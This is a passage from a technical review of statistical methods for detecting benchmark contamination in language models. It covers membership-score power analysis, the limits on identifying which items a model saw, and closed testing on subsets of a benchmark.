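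One untested assumption is that a model can fill in a missing detail, such as a name or date, if it has seen the item. The other is that a model does much better on a dataset it has seen than on an altered version of it. ConStat and PaCoST rely on a similar idea.

Fu and colleagues tested how well 12 membership scores could distinguish seen from unseen texts drawn from the same sources, usually with 1,000 of each. On pretraining data, the average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 for the sources they highlight. Results on fine-tuning data varied far more. For one medical model, the average AUC was 0.52 on one dataset and 0.74 on another, where the best score had an AUC of 0.99. A method that works well on one fine-tuning dataset may therefore do little better than chance on another.

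They also paired seen texts from one source with unseen texts from another. The AUC then depended mainly on which source was easier to predict, and much less on whether the model had seen the texts. LLM Dataset Inference had the same problem with mismatched splits.

The review also questions whether coding and reasoning tasks meet the order test's requirement of exchangeability. It gives no example of a task that doesn't, and a set of coding problems in random order is exchangeable.

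Later training can also weaken the evidence that a model saw a benchmark, as Singh notes.

### What does a negative result show?

In the audit, LLM Dataset Inference detected only 23 of 48 seen splits and wrongly flagged 14 of 96 unseen ones, so its negative results are weak evidence. If a maintainer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a benchmark, and the test has the same error rates there, a positive result would raise that probability to about 77%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 38%.

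A negative result can mean that the model didn't see the benchmark, or that the test had too little power to detect that it did. Shihab and colleagues developed a way to tell these apart. Let P0 be the distribution of a membership score over unseen items, and P1 its distribution over seen items. If the model saw a fraction α of the benchmark, the score of a randomly chosen item has the distribution

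Q = (1 − α)P0 + αP1.

This is a mixture: the score comes from P1 with probability α and from P0 otherwise. In the same notation, the score's efficacy is

e = |μ1 − μ0| / σ0,

where μ1 and μ0 are the mean scores of seen and unseen items, and σ0 is the standard deviation for unseen items. The mean of Q is μ0 + α(μ1 − μ0), so exposure moves the benchmark's average by α·e standard deviations. Dividing this by the standard error for m items, 1/√m, gives the standardised shift, α·e·√m, which determines the power of a test based on the average score.

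With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors from the clean mean in the direction expected from exposure. To do this 80% of the time, the shift has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.486 in total. The smallest exposed fraction that the test can detect with 80% power is therefore about

α_min = 2.486 / (e√m).

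Shihab and colleagues calculated this for several benchmark sizes:

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | not possible | not possible | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"Not possible" means the test would have less than 80% power even if the model had seen every item. Where the table gives a fraction, the test can sometimes detect a smaller one. At half the listed fraction, its power is about 34%.

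### How much can a test rule out on a typical benchmark?

The efficacy varies a lot between kinds of text. Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Taking only the more effective methods, the average AUC was about 0.88 on GSM8K, but between 0.50 and 0.64 on most other text. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs can be converted into efficacies, and then into the smallest fraction detectable on a 1,000-item benchmark:

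| AUC | Efficacy | Smallest detectable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 44% |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 0.88 | 1.66 | 5% |

A negative result in the last row would be fairly good evidence that the model saw less than 5% of the benchmark. In the first row, the test would miss the contamination about half the time even if the model had seen 300 of the 1,000 items.

In this reference's opening example, a model saw 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, so α is 0.1. With an efficacy of 1, the standardised shift is 0.1 × 1 × √1,000 = 3.16, and the power is about 94%. With an efficacy of 0.2, the shift would be only 0.63 and the power 16%, so the test would miss the contamination in about 84 of 100 such audits.

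The 94% power assumes that the auditor knows the clean mean exactly. Power falls to about 72% if the auditor estimates the mean from 1,000 clean controls, and to 41% with 250. A negative result can therefore be almost meaningless when there are few clean controls, even if the benchmark is large and the membership score is good.

A negative result is much more useful if the auditor also reports the smallest fraction of exposed items the test could have detected. "No evidence of contamination" could describe any of these audits, but a maintainer who knows that the test would probably have detected exposure to 12% of the items can judge how much contamination may remain.

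### Could a better test avoid the limit?

A better membership score would have a higher efficacy, but there is a ceiling for any given kind of observation, such as a model's log probabilities on each item. Shihab and colleagues express it through a quantity ρ, which measures how differently seen and unseen items behave. If r is the probability of an observation for a seen item divided by its probability for an unseen one, then

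ρ² = average of (r − 1)² over unseen items.

No score calculated from these observations can have an efficacy above ρ. For any test based on them, however clever, the power exceeds the false alarm rate by at most

½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

If a model saw 10 of 1,000 items and ρ is 1, this expression is about 0.16, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate has at most 21% power. If exposure left no trace in the observations, r would always be 1 and ρ would be 0. No test's power would then exceed its false alarm rate, whatever the size of the benchmark.

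The calculation assumes that the controls match the benchmark, that the items are independent and that training on some items doesn't change the model's behaviour on the rest. The last assumption is doubtful, since training on half of MuSR raised Olmo 3's accuracy on the other half by about as much as on the half it was trained on. The limit also applies only to the chosen kind of observation, so an auditor who can search the training data might still find a single copied item.

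### Testing the predictions

The formula for α_min comes from the same approximation as the sample-size formula that failed in all nine of Shihab and colleagues' well-matched comparisons. They split Wikipedia or news text at random into two halves of 700 items and trained each small language model on one half. They then used the sample-size formula to calculate how many items a test would need to detect a 20% exposed fraction with 80% power.

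The formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, and the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. Typically, the formula gave only about 60% of the items the test needed. In similar earlier trials, the efficacies had changed little between the planning and testing data. Shihab and colleagues think the likely cause is a combination of a cautious test and a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate with so few items, but they did not separate the two.

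They instead simulated the actual test by repeatedly drawing seen and unseen items from the planning data and running the test on each sample. They increased the sample size until the test reached 80% power with some margin. In eight of the nine comparisons, this gave a power between 79% and 92%, typically with about a third more items than necessary. In the ninth, the procedure produced no sample size because none that it tried was reliably large enough. This was correct, since the test had a power of 1% with the 22 items the formula gave for that comparison.

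The approximation should be more accurate for benchmarks with 1,000 items than for samples of 14 to 72. But none of these nine comparisons tested it at that size, so it is safer to treat the detectable fractions in the tables as optimistic.

### A guaranteed minimum for the exposed fraction

Shihab and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on α, which would tell a maintainer that the model saw at least a certain share of the benchmark. The bound needs a membership score between 0 and 1, a set of clean controls and a set of items that the model is known to have seen. It is

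α_low = (smallest plausible gap between the benchmark and the clean controls) / (largest plausible gap between the seen and the clean controls),

or zero if the result is negative. To get the plausible gaps, they add or subtract an error margin for each group's average. For 95% confidence, the margin for a group of n items is √(ln(120) / 2n).

The guarantee holds for any shape of score distribution if the controls match, but these margins are very wide. With 512 benchmark items and 250 clean controls, they add up to about 0.17. In the six comparisons at this size, the average scores of seen and unseen items differed by at most 0.26. If the model had seen a fifth of the benchmark, even that largest difference would produce an expected gap of only 0.2 × 0.26, or about 0.05. This is far smaller than the margins, so the bound would be zero.

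The bound never rose above zero in the experiments. To certify an exposed fraction of 10% to 20%, an auditor would need between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in both the benchmark and the clean controls, depending on the score. A bound above zero would be strong evidence of contamination, but at realistic sizes an auditor can't tell from a bound of zero whether the model saw the benchmark.

These calculations require items known to be in the training data and items known not to be, and outsiders who audit a closed model rarely have them. They can still run a test, but if it finds nothing, they don't know how much contamination it could have missed.

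## Why does a positive verdict not say which examples were seen?

A maintainer who gets a positive result has good reason to distrust the benchmark score, but still doesn't know which items to delete. A dataset-level test rejects a claim about all the items together, which leaves open which of them the model saw. An auditor can check the membership scores of individual items, but these are usually such weak evidence that a list of flagged items either includes many unseen ones or is nearly empty.

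### What rejecting the null hypothesis establishes

For a benchmark with m items, let M_1 be 1 if the model saw item 1 and 0 if it didn't, and so on up to M_m. The claim that the model saw none of the benchmark is

M_1 = M_2 = … = M_m = 0.

The null hypothesis is that the model saw none of the benchmark's items. A single seen item makes this false, so rejecting it supports only the conclusion that the model saw at least one. If a benchmark has three items, A, B and C, the model may have seen any one of them, any two or all three. A positive result is compatible with all seven possibilities, and each would require removing a different set of items. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, there are about 10^301 possibilities.

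Identifying which items were seen requires a separate null hypothesis for each one. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use M_j = 0 as the null hypothesis for item j. A maintainer with 1,000 items then has 1,000 hypotheses to test instead of one, and could be wrong about any of them. Liu and colleagues argue that contamination research needs a credible set of items to remove, with a limit on the expected share that are wrongly included.

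A dataset-level test can detect contamination without information about which items the model saw. Shihab and colleagues prove this for the case where the model saw a small, fixed part of a large benchmark. In that case, a test can reach the best possible power by applying the same formula to every item's result and adding up the outputs. Swapping the results of two items leaves the sum unchanged. If one model saw items 1 to 100 and another saw items 901 to 1,000, with the same effect on each item, the test is equally likely to flag either model.

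The result doesn't reveal the number of seen items either. The power of a test based on the average score depends on the exposed fraction multiplied by the efficacy. On a 1,000-item benchmark, the power is about 94% in each of these cases:

- The model saw 100 items and the efficacy is 1.
- The model saw 500 items and the efficacy is 0.2.
- The model saw all 1,000 items and the efficacy is 0.1.

The maintainer should keep 900 items in the first case and none in the last.

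### What the tests compare

The order test can't examine one item at a time, because a single item has no order to shuffle. A strong link between two neighbouring items might suggest that the model saw both, but Oren and colleagues measure whole shards, not pairs.

ConStat's δ is a difference between two averages. In the running example, the model scores 63% instead of 60%, so exposure added 30 correct answers. δ doesn't identify which of the 630 correct answers these are. Even a list of the 30 would leave out items the model saw, because it saw 100 and would have answered 60 of them correctly anyway.

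The reference benchmark doesn't show which examples were seen. New synthetic items have no counterparts in the original benchmark, so a maintainer can't compare scores item by item. Rephrased items do have counterparts, and a maintainer could list the questions that the model answers correctly only in the original wording. But models without any exposure also change their answers when the wording changes, so the list would include unseen items. If it included 30% of 100 seen items and 10% of 900 unseen ones, it would contain 30 seen items and 90 unseen ones.

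LLM Dataset Inference does give every item a number, but that number measures how much the item resembles the benchmark rather than the controls. It comes from a linear model, which Maini and colleagues fit by labelling every benchmark item 0 and every control 1, because they don't know which benchmark items the language model saw. If the language model saw a tenth of them, nine in ten of the items labelled 0 are unseen. The t-test uses the numbers only to compare the two groups' means.

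Maini and colleagues cite their earlier theorem, proved in a simplified setting, that the accuracy of guesses about single items falls towards chance as the training set grows. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise connects the shift towards dataset-level methods with the growth of models and training sets. Combining texts suits a copyright dispute, where a novelist usually cares whether a developer used the book, not whether it used a particular sentence. But a maintainer who wants to delete contaminated items needs to know which ones were in the training data.

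*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) adapts dataset inference to single documents by splitting each one into paragraphs and combining the paragraphs' scores. The method requires a document with many paragraphs, and most benchmark questions have only one.

Repeated measurements of one question can't replace measurements of many questions. Shihab and colleagues count all the replies, altered versions and token probabilities from one question as a single observation, because treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's replies, but it doesn't change how predictable the question is, and predictability makes an unseen question look seen.

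### How many seen items could an auditor name?

Suppose an auditor has a membership score for each of the 1,000 items. The scores of the 900 unseen items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of the 100 seen items follow the same curve moved up by 1, so the efficacy is 1. This assumption is fairly generous to the auditor, since Shihab and colleagues measured an effect of about this size for four verbatim copies of each item.

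The whole-benchmark test has a power of about 94% here if the auditor knows the mean score of unseen items. To name individual items, the auditor picks a cutoff c and lists every item that scores above it. If Z is a draw from the standard bell curve, the expected numbers on the list are

seen items: 100 × P(Z > c − 1)

unseen items: 900 × P(Z > c).

| Cutoff | Seen items named | Unseen items named | Share of names that are wrong |
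|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 143 | 74% |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 56% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 17% |
| 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10% |

Raising the cutoff makes the list more accurate but removes almost everything from it. For 10% of the names to be wrong, there must be nine seen items on the list for every unseen one. The benchmark has nine times as many unseen items as seen ones, so a seen item has to be 9 × 9 = 81 times as likely as an unseen one to score above the cutoff:

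P(Z > c − 1) / P(Z > c) = 81.

This ratio is only 7 at a cutoff of 2 and 43 at a cutoff of 4. It reaches 81 at about 4.7, and only about one seen item in 8,600 scores that high. With 100 seen items in the benchmark, the auditor would therefore expect to find an average of 0.01 seen items per audit, or about one in a hundred audits.

The definition of the error rate affects this figure but not the conclusion. The 10% above is the expected number of wrong names divided by the expected number of names. Liu and colleagues' false identification rate is instead the average share of wrong names on a list, with an empty list counted as having no errors. Empty lists lower the average, so the auditor could meet a 10% limit with a cutoff of about 3.6. The list would still be empty more than half the time and would contain an average of 0.4 seen items. When it wasn't empty, about 23% of its names would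 be wrong.

Knowing that exactly 100 items were seen would not help much either. If the auditor named the 100 highest-scoring items, about 33 would be seen and 67 unseen. A maintainer who deleted them would lose 67 sound questions and keep 67 contaminated ones. Even the single highest-scoring item would be unseen about three times in ten.

### What a correct answer reveals

If the auditor knows only which questions the model answered correctly, the evidence about each item is weaker still. The model in the running example solves 90% of seen items and 60% of unseen ones, so a correct answer is 1.5 times as likely on a seen item. Before looking at the answer, the chance that the model saw an item is 10%. After a correct answer, it is

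(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%.

A wrong answer lowers the chance that the model saw the item to about 3%, but doesn't rule it out. If the maintainer treated all 630 correctly answered items as seen, they would be wrong about 540 of them. Yet the same answers, combined, gave the test in the opening example a 62% chance of detecting the contamination.

### When are seen items easier to name?

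An auditor can name more items if the model saw more of the benchmark or if exposure left a stronger trace. Each row of this table uses the cutoff at which 10% of the names are wrong, for a benchmark of 1,000 items:

| Seen items | Efficacy | Power of the whole-benchmark test | Cutoff | Seen items named | Unseen items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 94% | 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.66 | over 99% | 3.1 | 7 | 0.8 |
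| 100 | 2 | over 99% | 2.8 | 22 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | over 99% | 2.4 | 74 | 8 |
| 500 | 1 | over 99% | 2.3 | 48 | 5 |

When the model saw half the benchmark, there is only one unseen item for every seen one, so a seen item has to be 9 times as likely to pass the cutoff as an unseen one, instead of 81 times. The auditor can then use a cutoff of 2.3 and would find about 10% of the seen items.

A stronger trace helps even more. With an efficacy of 3, the auditor finds 74 of the 100 seen items. Even with an efficacy of 1.66, the unusually good result on GSM8K with OLMo 2, the auditor would find only 7.

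A longer benchmark doesn't make it easier to identify which items the model saw. If the model saw 1,000 of 10,000 items, the whole-benchmark test would almost never miss the contamination at an efficacy of 1. But there would still be nine unseen items for every seen one, so the cutoff would still be 4.7, and the expected number of seen items on the list would be 0.12 out of 1,000.

### Detection without identification in statistics

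Statisticians studied this gap long before anyone applied it to language models. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, begin with a story from the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring whether the whole collection has more significant results than chance would produce:

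√n × (share significant − a) / √(a(1 − a)),

where n is the number of tests and a is the significance level. Donoho and Jin calculate this quantity at many levels and take the largest value, a method called higher criticism.

An auditor can detect an excess of high scores without being able to identify the seen items. In the example with an efficacy of 1, about 23 items would score above 2 if the benchmark were clean. With 100 seen items, the expected number is 36. Tukey's formula gives about 2.9 for that difference, and he suggested treating values of 2 or more as significant. But only about 16 of those 36 items would be seen ones, and the auditor can't tell them apart from the other 20 by their scores.

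The theory uses the same kind of mixture as the calculation above. A share ε of the n scores has mean μ and the rest have mean 0, so ε is the exposed fraction and μ is the efficacy. To study what happens as n grows, Donoho and Jin write

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n).

A larger β means rarer seen items, and a larger r means a stronger trace. When the model saw fewer than about √n items (β above ½), the average score barely moves, but other tests can still work. They succeed reliably in large samples if r is above a boundary that Donoho and Jin credit to the mathematician Yuri Ingster:

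ρ*(β) = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾,

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1.

Below this boundary, every test fails. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it without knowing ε or μ.

Identifying the signals (scores with a raised mean, such as those of seen items) requires a larger r than detecting that some exist. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, divide the possible combinations of β and r into four regions. As r increases, the signals are first undetectable, then detectable but not recoverable, then almost fully recoverable, and finally exactly recoverable. In the "Not Recoverable but Detectable" region, a test can show that signals exist, but any method of picking them out makes about as many mistakes, counting both wrong picks and missed signals, as there are signals.

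The example with 100 seen items and an efficacy of 1 falls in this region, with β = 0.33 and r = 0.07. An auditor who names nothing makes 100 mistakes, because the list omits every seen item. To minimize expected mistakes, the auditor should name every item that is more likely seen than unseen, which means every item with a score above 2.7. The auditor then makes 98.7 mistakes on average, so even the best use of the scores avoids only about 1.3 mistakes.

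An auditor can't do better by using the same scores more cleverly. Jin and Ke show that when the noise in different scores is unrelated, a simple cutoff performs essentially as well as any other selection method. They also discuss the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the share of wrongly flagged examples among all those flagged. When signals are rare and weak, the procedure stays within that limit but finds very few of them.

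Recovering most of the signals becomes possible when r is greater than β. In terms of the exposed fraction and the efficacy, this condition is

μ > √(2 ln(1/ε)).

This threshold doesn't depend on the number of items, so a longer benchmark doesn't help. Almost full recovery requires an efficacy above about 2.1 if the model saw 10% of the items and above about 3.0 if it saw 1%. Detection requires much less, with a boundary at about 1.5 when the model saw 10 of 1,000 items. To recover all 100 seen items in the running example without a mistake, the auditor would need an efficacy of about 6.8. *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) studies both exact and almost full recovery, and describes a critical signal strength of this kind, above which almost full recovery is possible and below which it is not.

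These boundaries are exact only as n becomes very large. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, note that real samples shift gradually from failure to success, although the range in between is fairly narrow when n is large. With an efficacy of 3, the running example falls in the theory's "almost fully recoverable" region, but the direct calculation found 74 of the 100 seen items.

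One of their simulations shows how much harder it can be to identify raised scores than to detect that some exist. They generated a million scores and raised the mean of one in a thousand by 2. Over 100 repetitions, higher criticism clearly separated these collections from collections with no raised scores. An auditor who tried to name the thousand raised scores, allowing 10% of the named scores to be wrong, would need a cutoff of about 5.3 and would find an average of 0.4 raised scores.

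### What if the model has memorised an item?

Individual seen items can sometimes be identified, as in OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified. If a model reproduces a long and arbitrary passage from one task, that is strong evidence that it saw that task, whatever the results on the other 499. Shihab and colleagues allow for this in their theory. Their limit on detection no longer applies when seen items can produce behaviour that unseen items never produce, and a single such item is then enough for detection.

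Ordinary membership scores can also be strong in some settings. Shihab and colleagues further trained Pythia-410M on 700 Wikipedia texts and measured efficacies of 4.3 and 4.6 on two samples. If scores are bell-shaped and efficacy is 4.3, an auditor could name about 98 of 100 seen items with 10% errors. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the bell-curve approximation also overstated a test's power on these texts (80% predicted, 56% observed). A classifier using only the text could also tell the seen and unseen groups apart slightly better than chance.

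Liu and colleagues used Min-K% scores to select WikiMIA pages that a much larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had seen, and allowed up to half of the selected pages to be unseen. A standard procedure found 52% of the seen pages, and their own found 86%. But half of WikiMIA's pages are unseen, so selecting every page would also meet that limit. The difference in dates between seen and unseen pages probably also improved the results.

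Strong memorisation of a few items can even make them easier to name than the whole contamination is to detect. Suppose the model saw 100 items but memorised only five, which score 6 on average, while the other 95 look exactly like unseen items. A cutoff of 4.7 would find four or five of the memorised items, with almost no risk of a wrong name. A test based on the average score would flag the benchmark only about 24% of the time, because five high scores hardly move the average of 1,000. (A test based on the highest score would do much better.)

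The auditor would have to be sure that unseen items almost never score above 4.7. Under the bell curve, only about one in 770,000 does. A few hundred clean controls are too few to check such a small probability, and real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. For example, a famous quotation in an unseen question could give it a very high score.

A positive verdict alone can't show which items the model saw, because different sets of seen items can produce the same result. The item scores behind the verdict can sometimes identify a few, if exposure raised their scores enough and the auditor knows how often unseen items score as high. Items that aren't identified this way may also have been seen. In the example with five memorised items, the other 95 seen items would stay in the benchmark, and no cutoff on these scores could separate them from the 900 that the model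 never saw.

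## Can the test be repeated on parts of the benchmark?

A maintainer with a positive result could test each subject separately, then test smaller parts of any subject that tests positive, until only a short list of examples is left. The results need only a simple correction if the maintainer chooses the parts before anyone looks at the scores, but choosing parts because their scores look suspicious requires a different method, which rarely gives a short list when the scores are weak.

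### Groups fixed in advance

Many benchmarks have natural groups, such as school subjects or source websites. A leak may affect some groups and not others, for example if a crawler collected one website's solutions page. The auditor can test each group against the null hypothesis that none of its items were in the model's training data, as Oren and colleagues did with MMLU's subject files.

With 50 groups and a limit of 0.05, a clean benchmark would give 2.5 false positives on average. If the groups are independent, about 92% of audits of clean benchmarks would give at least one. The Bonferroni correction, also used for the 28 order tests, lowers the limit for each group to 0.05/50 = 0.001 and keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

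The stricter limit means that each group needs more items. Shihab and colleagues' formula gives these sizes for 80% power, if the model saw every item in the group and the auditor knows the mean score of unseen items:

| Efficacy | Items needed for a single group | Items needed in each of 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 618 | about 1,550 |

An auditor could test the subjects of a large benchmark one by one if the efficacy were 0.5, but with an efficacy of 0.1, the benchmark would need more than 77,000 items.

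Real audits need larger groups than this. When the samples were small, the formula typically gave only about 60% of the necessary items, so a result of 25 probably means the auditor needs closer to 40. If the model saw only half of the group, the auditor needs four times as many items. Shihab and colleagues count near-duplicates as one item, so a group of 60 questions made by rewording 12 originals has an effective size of 12.

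Each group also needs its own clean controls, because history questions may simply be easier to predict than the benchmark as a whole.

Whether splitting the benchmark helps depends on how the seen items are spread. In the example where a model saw 100 of 1,000 items and the efficacy is 1, suppose the benchmark has 20 subjects with 50 items each. If the 100 seen items make up two whole subjects, the corrected tests will almost certainly flag both. If they are spread evenly, with five in each subject, each test has only about 2% power. The chance of flagging at least one subject is then about 30%, whereas a single test of the whole benchmark has a 94% chance of detecting the contamination.

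A positive result for a group still means only that the model saw at least one of its items. It can justify removing the whole group, without identifying which items were seen, if the items probably leaked together or if the maintainer is willing to lose some questions the model hasn't seen.

### Groups chosen after looking at the scores

Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items is clean, and an auditor computes a membership score for each item. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The auditor picks the 100 most suspicious items and tests them as a group.

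The 100 highest of 1,000 such scores average about 1.75. An ordinary test assumes that nobody chose the items by their scores, in which case the average for 100 unseen items should be near zero, with a standard error of about 0.1. The observed average is 17.5 standard errors too high, which corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁸. The model saw none of these items, so the result is due only to the auditor picking the highest scores.

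A Bonferroni correction for one or even 50 groups wouldn't fix this, because the auditor has in effect searched all of the roughly 10¹³⁹ possible groups of 100 items.

Brain imaging researchers have the same problem. They divide a scan into small cubes called voxels, and a standard test can show that a cluster of voxels contains activity without showing where. The larger the cluster, the less researchers know about where the activity is, which Chen, Goeman and colleagues (2022) call the spatial specificity paradox in *Adaptive Cluster Thresholding with Spatial Activation Guarantees Using All-resolutions Inference*. Running further tests inside the cluster ("drilling down") uses the same data twice and raises the false alarm rate, according to *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020).

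Selection can have a large effect even in a small dataset. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, used ten body measurements of 22 men to predict their body mass. A standard selection procedure kept four, all with p-values below 0.04. Once they allowed for this selection, they could be confident only that at least one of the four was relevant.

Auditors can make the same mistake with methods as with items. In *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023) tried several scoring methods and several tests, then kept the most impressive result. This "cherry-picking" also produced too many false alarms. An auditor who tries a dozen membership scores on a benchmark and reports the best one has the same problem.

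An auditor can look at the scores before choosing which group of items to test, as long as the test uses different items. For example, the auditor could score a random half of the benchmark, notice that the law questions look suspicious, and test the law questions in the other half. This works for groups defined by their content, but not for "the 100 highest-scoring items", which have no counterpart in the other half.

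### Deleting items until the test is negative

A maintainer might instead delete the most suspicious item, repeat the test on the rest, and continue until the p-value rises above 0.05. The remaining items would then seem clean.

In the example with 100 seen items and an efficacy of 1, the p-value would typically rise above 0.05 after about 18 deletions. About nine of the deleted items would be seen and nine unseen, so about 91 seen items would remain in the benchmark.

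The test turns negative so early because it uses the average score, and deleting a few very high scores can lower the average quickly. After about 42 deletions, the average would match that of a clean benchmark, although 82 seen items would remain. By then, the comparison with clean controls is no longer fair, because the maintainer has removed the highest scores from the benchmark but not from the controls.

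Even without this problem, a negative result on the remaining items would be weak evidence that they are uncontaminated, because deleting seen items lowers the exposed fraction and makes the test less powerful.

### Closed testing

There is a valid way to examine any group after looking at the scores. Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel (1976), in *On Closed Testing Procedures with Special Reference to Ordered Analysis of Variance*, introduced a method called closed testing. Goeman and Solari showed that it also gives a lower bound on the number of false null hypotheses in any group. For a benchmark, this is a lower bound on the number of seen items. The method has three steps:

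1. Test every possible group of items, each against the null hypothesis that the model saw none of that group. Use the ordinary limit of 0.05.
2. Reject a group's null hypothesis only if the test was significant for that group and for every larger group that contains it.
3. For any group of interest, find its largest subset that step 2 did not reject. The size of the group minus the size of this subset is the lower bound on its number of seen items.

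This involves an enormous number of tests, but only the test of T has to be right, where T is the group of all items the model did not see. That test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. When it gives no false alarm, step 2 can't reject any group made up entirely of unseen items, because T contains every such group. The unseen items in any group then form a subset that step 2 did not reject, so their number can't exceed the limit from step 3.

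All the bounds therefore hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time, so an auditor can look at as many as they like, choose the most interesting group, and report its bound without further correction.

### An example with three items

Suppose items A, B and C have scores of 1.9, 1.4 and 1.2, on a scale where unseen items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the test of a group with k items is significant when its scores add up to at least 1.645 × √k:

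| Group | Sum of scores | Sum needed | Significant? | Seen items, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4.5 | 2.85 | Yes | 2 |
| A, B | 3.3 | 2.33 | Yes | 1 |
| A, C | 3.1 | 2.33 | Yes | 1 |
| B, C | 2.6 | 2.33 | Yes | 1 |
| A | 1.9 | 1.64 | Yes | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.64 | No | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.64 | No | 0 |

The test was significant for item A and for all three larger groups that contain it, so the auditor can reject A's null hypothesis and name A as seen. The largest subset that was not rejected has one item, so the model saw at least 3 − 1 = 2 of the benchmark's items. The second one is B or C, but the auditor can't say which.

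If A had scored 1.5 instead, the test would still be significant for every pair and for all three items together, but not for any single item. The auditor could say that the model saw at least two of the three items, but could not name one. With lower scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, only the group of three would be significant, and the auditor could say that the model saw at least one of them.

Step 2 protects against naming an item that scored high by chance. Even if the model had seen none of three items, the highest-scoring one would pass the test for a single item about 14% of the time. If A scored 1.9, B 0.2 and C −0.5, the test of A alone would be significant. But A and B together would score only 2.1, below the required 2.33, so the auditor could not name A.

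Goeman and Solari give an example with 16 possible side effects of a drug. Two standard corrections for multiple tests found no significant side effect. Closed testing showed with 95% confidence that at least five of the ten side effects with the lowest p-values were real. The calculation assumes that the 16 results are independent, which Goeman and Solari admit is open to dispute.

Closed testing can put a lower bound on the number of seen items in a group, but never an upper bound. It therefore can't show that the items left after a deletion are clean.

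### Why weak scores don't give a short list

Nobody can test every possible group in a benchmark of 1,000 items. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence*, show that for tests based on sums, only a few groups matter. If S is the group of interest and J_i is the group of the i least suspicious items outside it, the p-value of S after closed testing is

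p̄(S) = the largest value of p(S ∪ J_i), for i from 0 to the number of items outside S.

The group has to remain significant when the auditor adds the least suspicious items from the rest of the benchmark. Those items have low scores, which can cancel out the group's high scores if the group is small.

In the example with 100 seen items and an efficacy of 1, the 1,000 scores typically add up to about 100, and a sum of 52 is enough for the whole benchmark to be significant. About 466 items score below zero by chance, and their scores add up to about −367. To offset these and still reach significance, the scores on a short list must add up to roughly 414. The 18 highest scores add up to only about 49, and the 100 highest to about 196. The auditor would have to list roughly the 334 highest-scoring items to support the claim that the model saw even one of them.

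The bound for the whole benchmark is more informative. The test remains significant until the auditor removes about 18 items, so the model saw at least 18 of the 1,000. This 18 has a different meaning from the 18 in the deletion example. About half of the 18 highest-scoring items are unseen, so the bound does not show which items the model saw.

The bound of 18 is also far below the true number, and it varies a lot by chance. If the scores added up to 68 instead of 100, one standard error lower, the bound would fall to about 6. If the model had seen all 1,000 items with an efficacy of 0.1, the bound would typically be about 20.

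When the result for the whole benchmark is only just significant, removing a single high score makes the test negative. The auditor can then say only that the model saw at least one of these thousand items. The shortest list that would support the same claim contains nearly half the benchmark.

### Does another test give shorter lists?

The test based on sums works best when many items each give a little evidence. An auditor could instead use the Simes test, which is more sensitive to a few very low p-values. Its result is significant if, for some i, the i-th lowest p-value in a group of k items is no more than 0.05 × i/k.

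*Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) finds that all useful bounds from closed testing with the Simes test concern items that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would also select at the same limit. If that procedure selects nothing, as is usual with rare and weak signals, closed testing with the Simes test gives no useful bound for any group.

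Short lists are at a disadvantage with other tests too. Tian and colleagues measure how much choosing a list freely raises its p-value by dividing the p-value after closed testing by the ordinary one. For a test based on the Bonferroni correction, this ratio is the number of items in the benchmark divided by the number in the list, provided the list's p-value is small enough. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, closed testing multiplies the p-value of a 10-item list by 100 and that of a 500-item list by 2.

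*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) raised the concern that Goeman and Solari's method works well for a few dozen hypotheses but loses power with hundreds. Later results by Goeman and colleagues partly answer this. If the signals are strong enough for the Simes test to detect, the method keeps its power as the number of hypotheses grows, but only for groups that make up a substantial share of the total, so these results don't help a maintainer who wants a short list.

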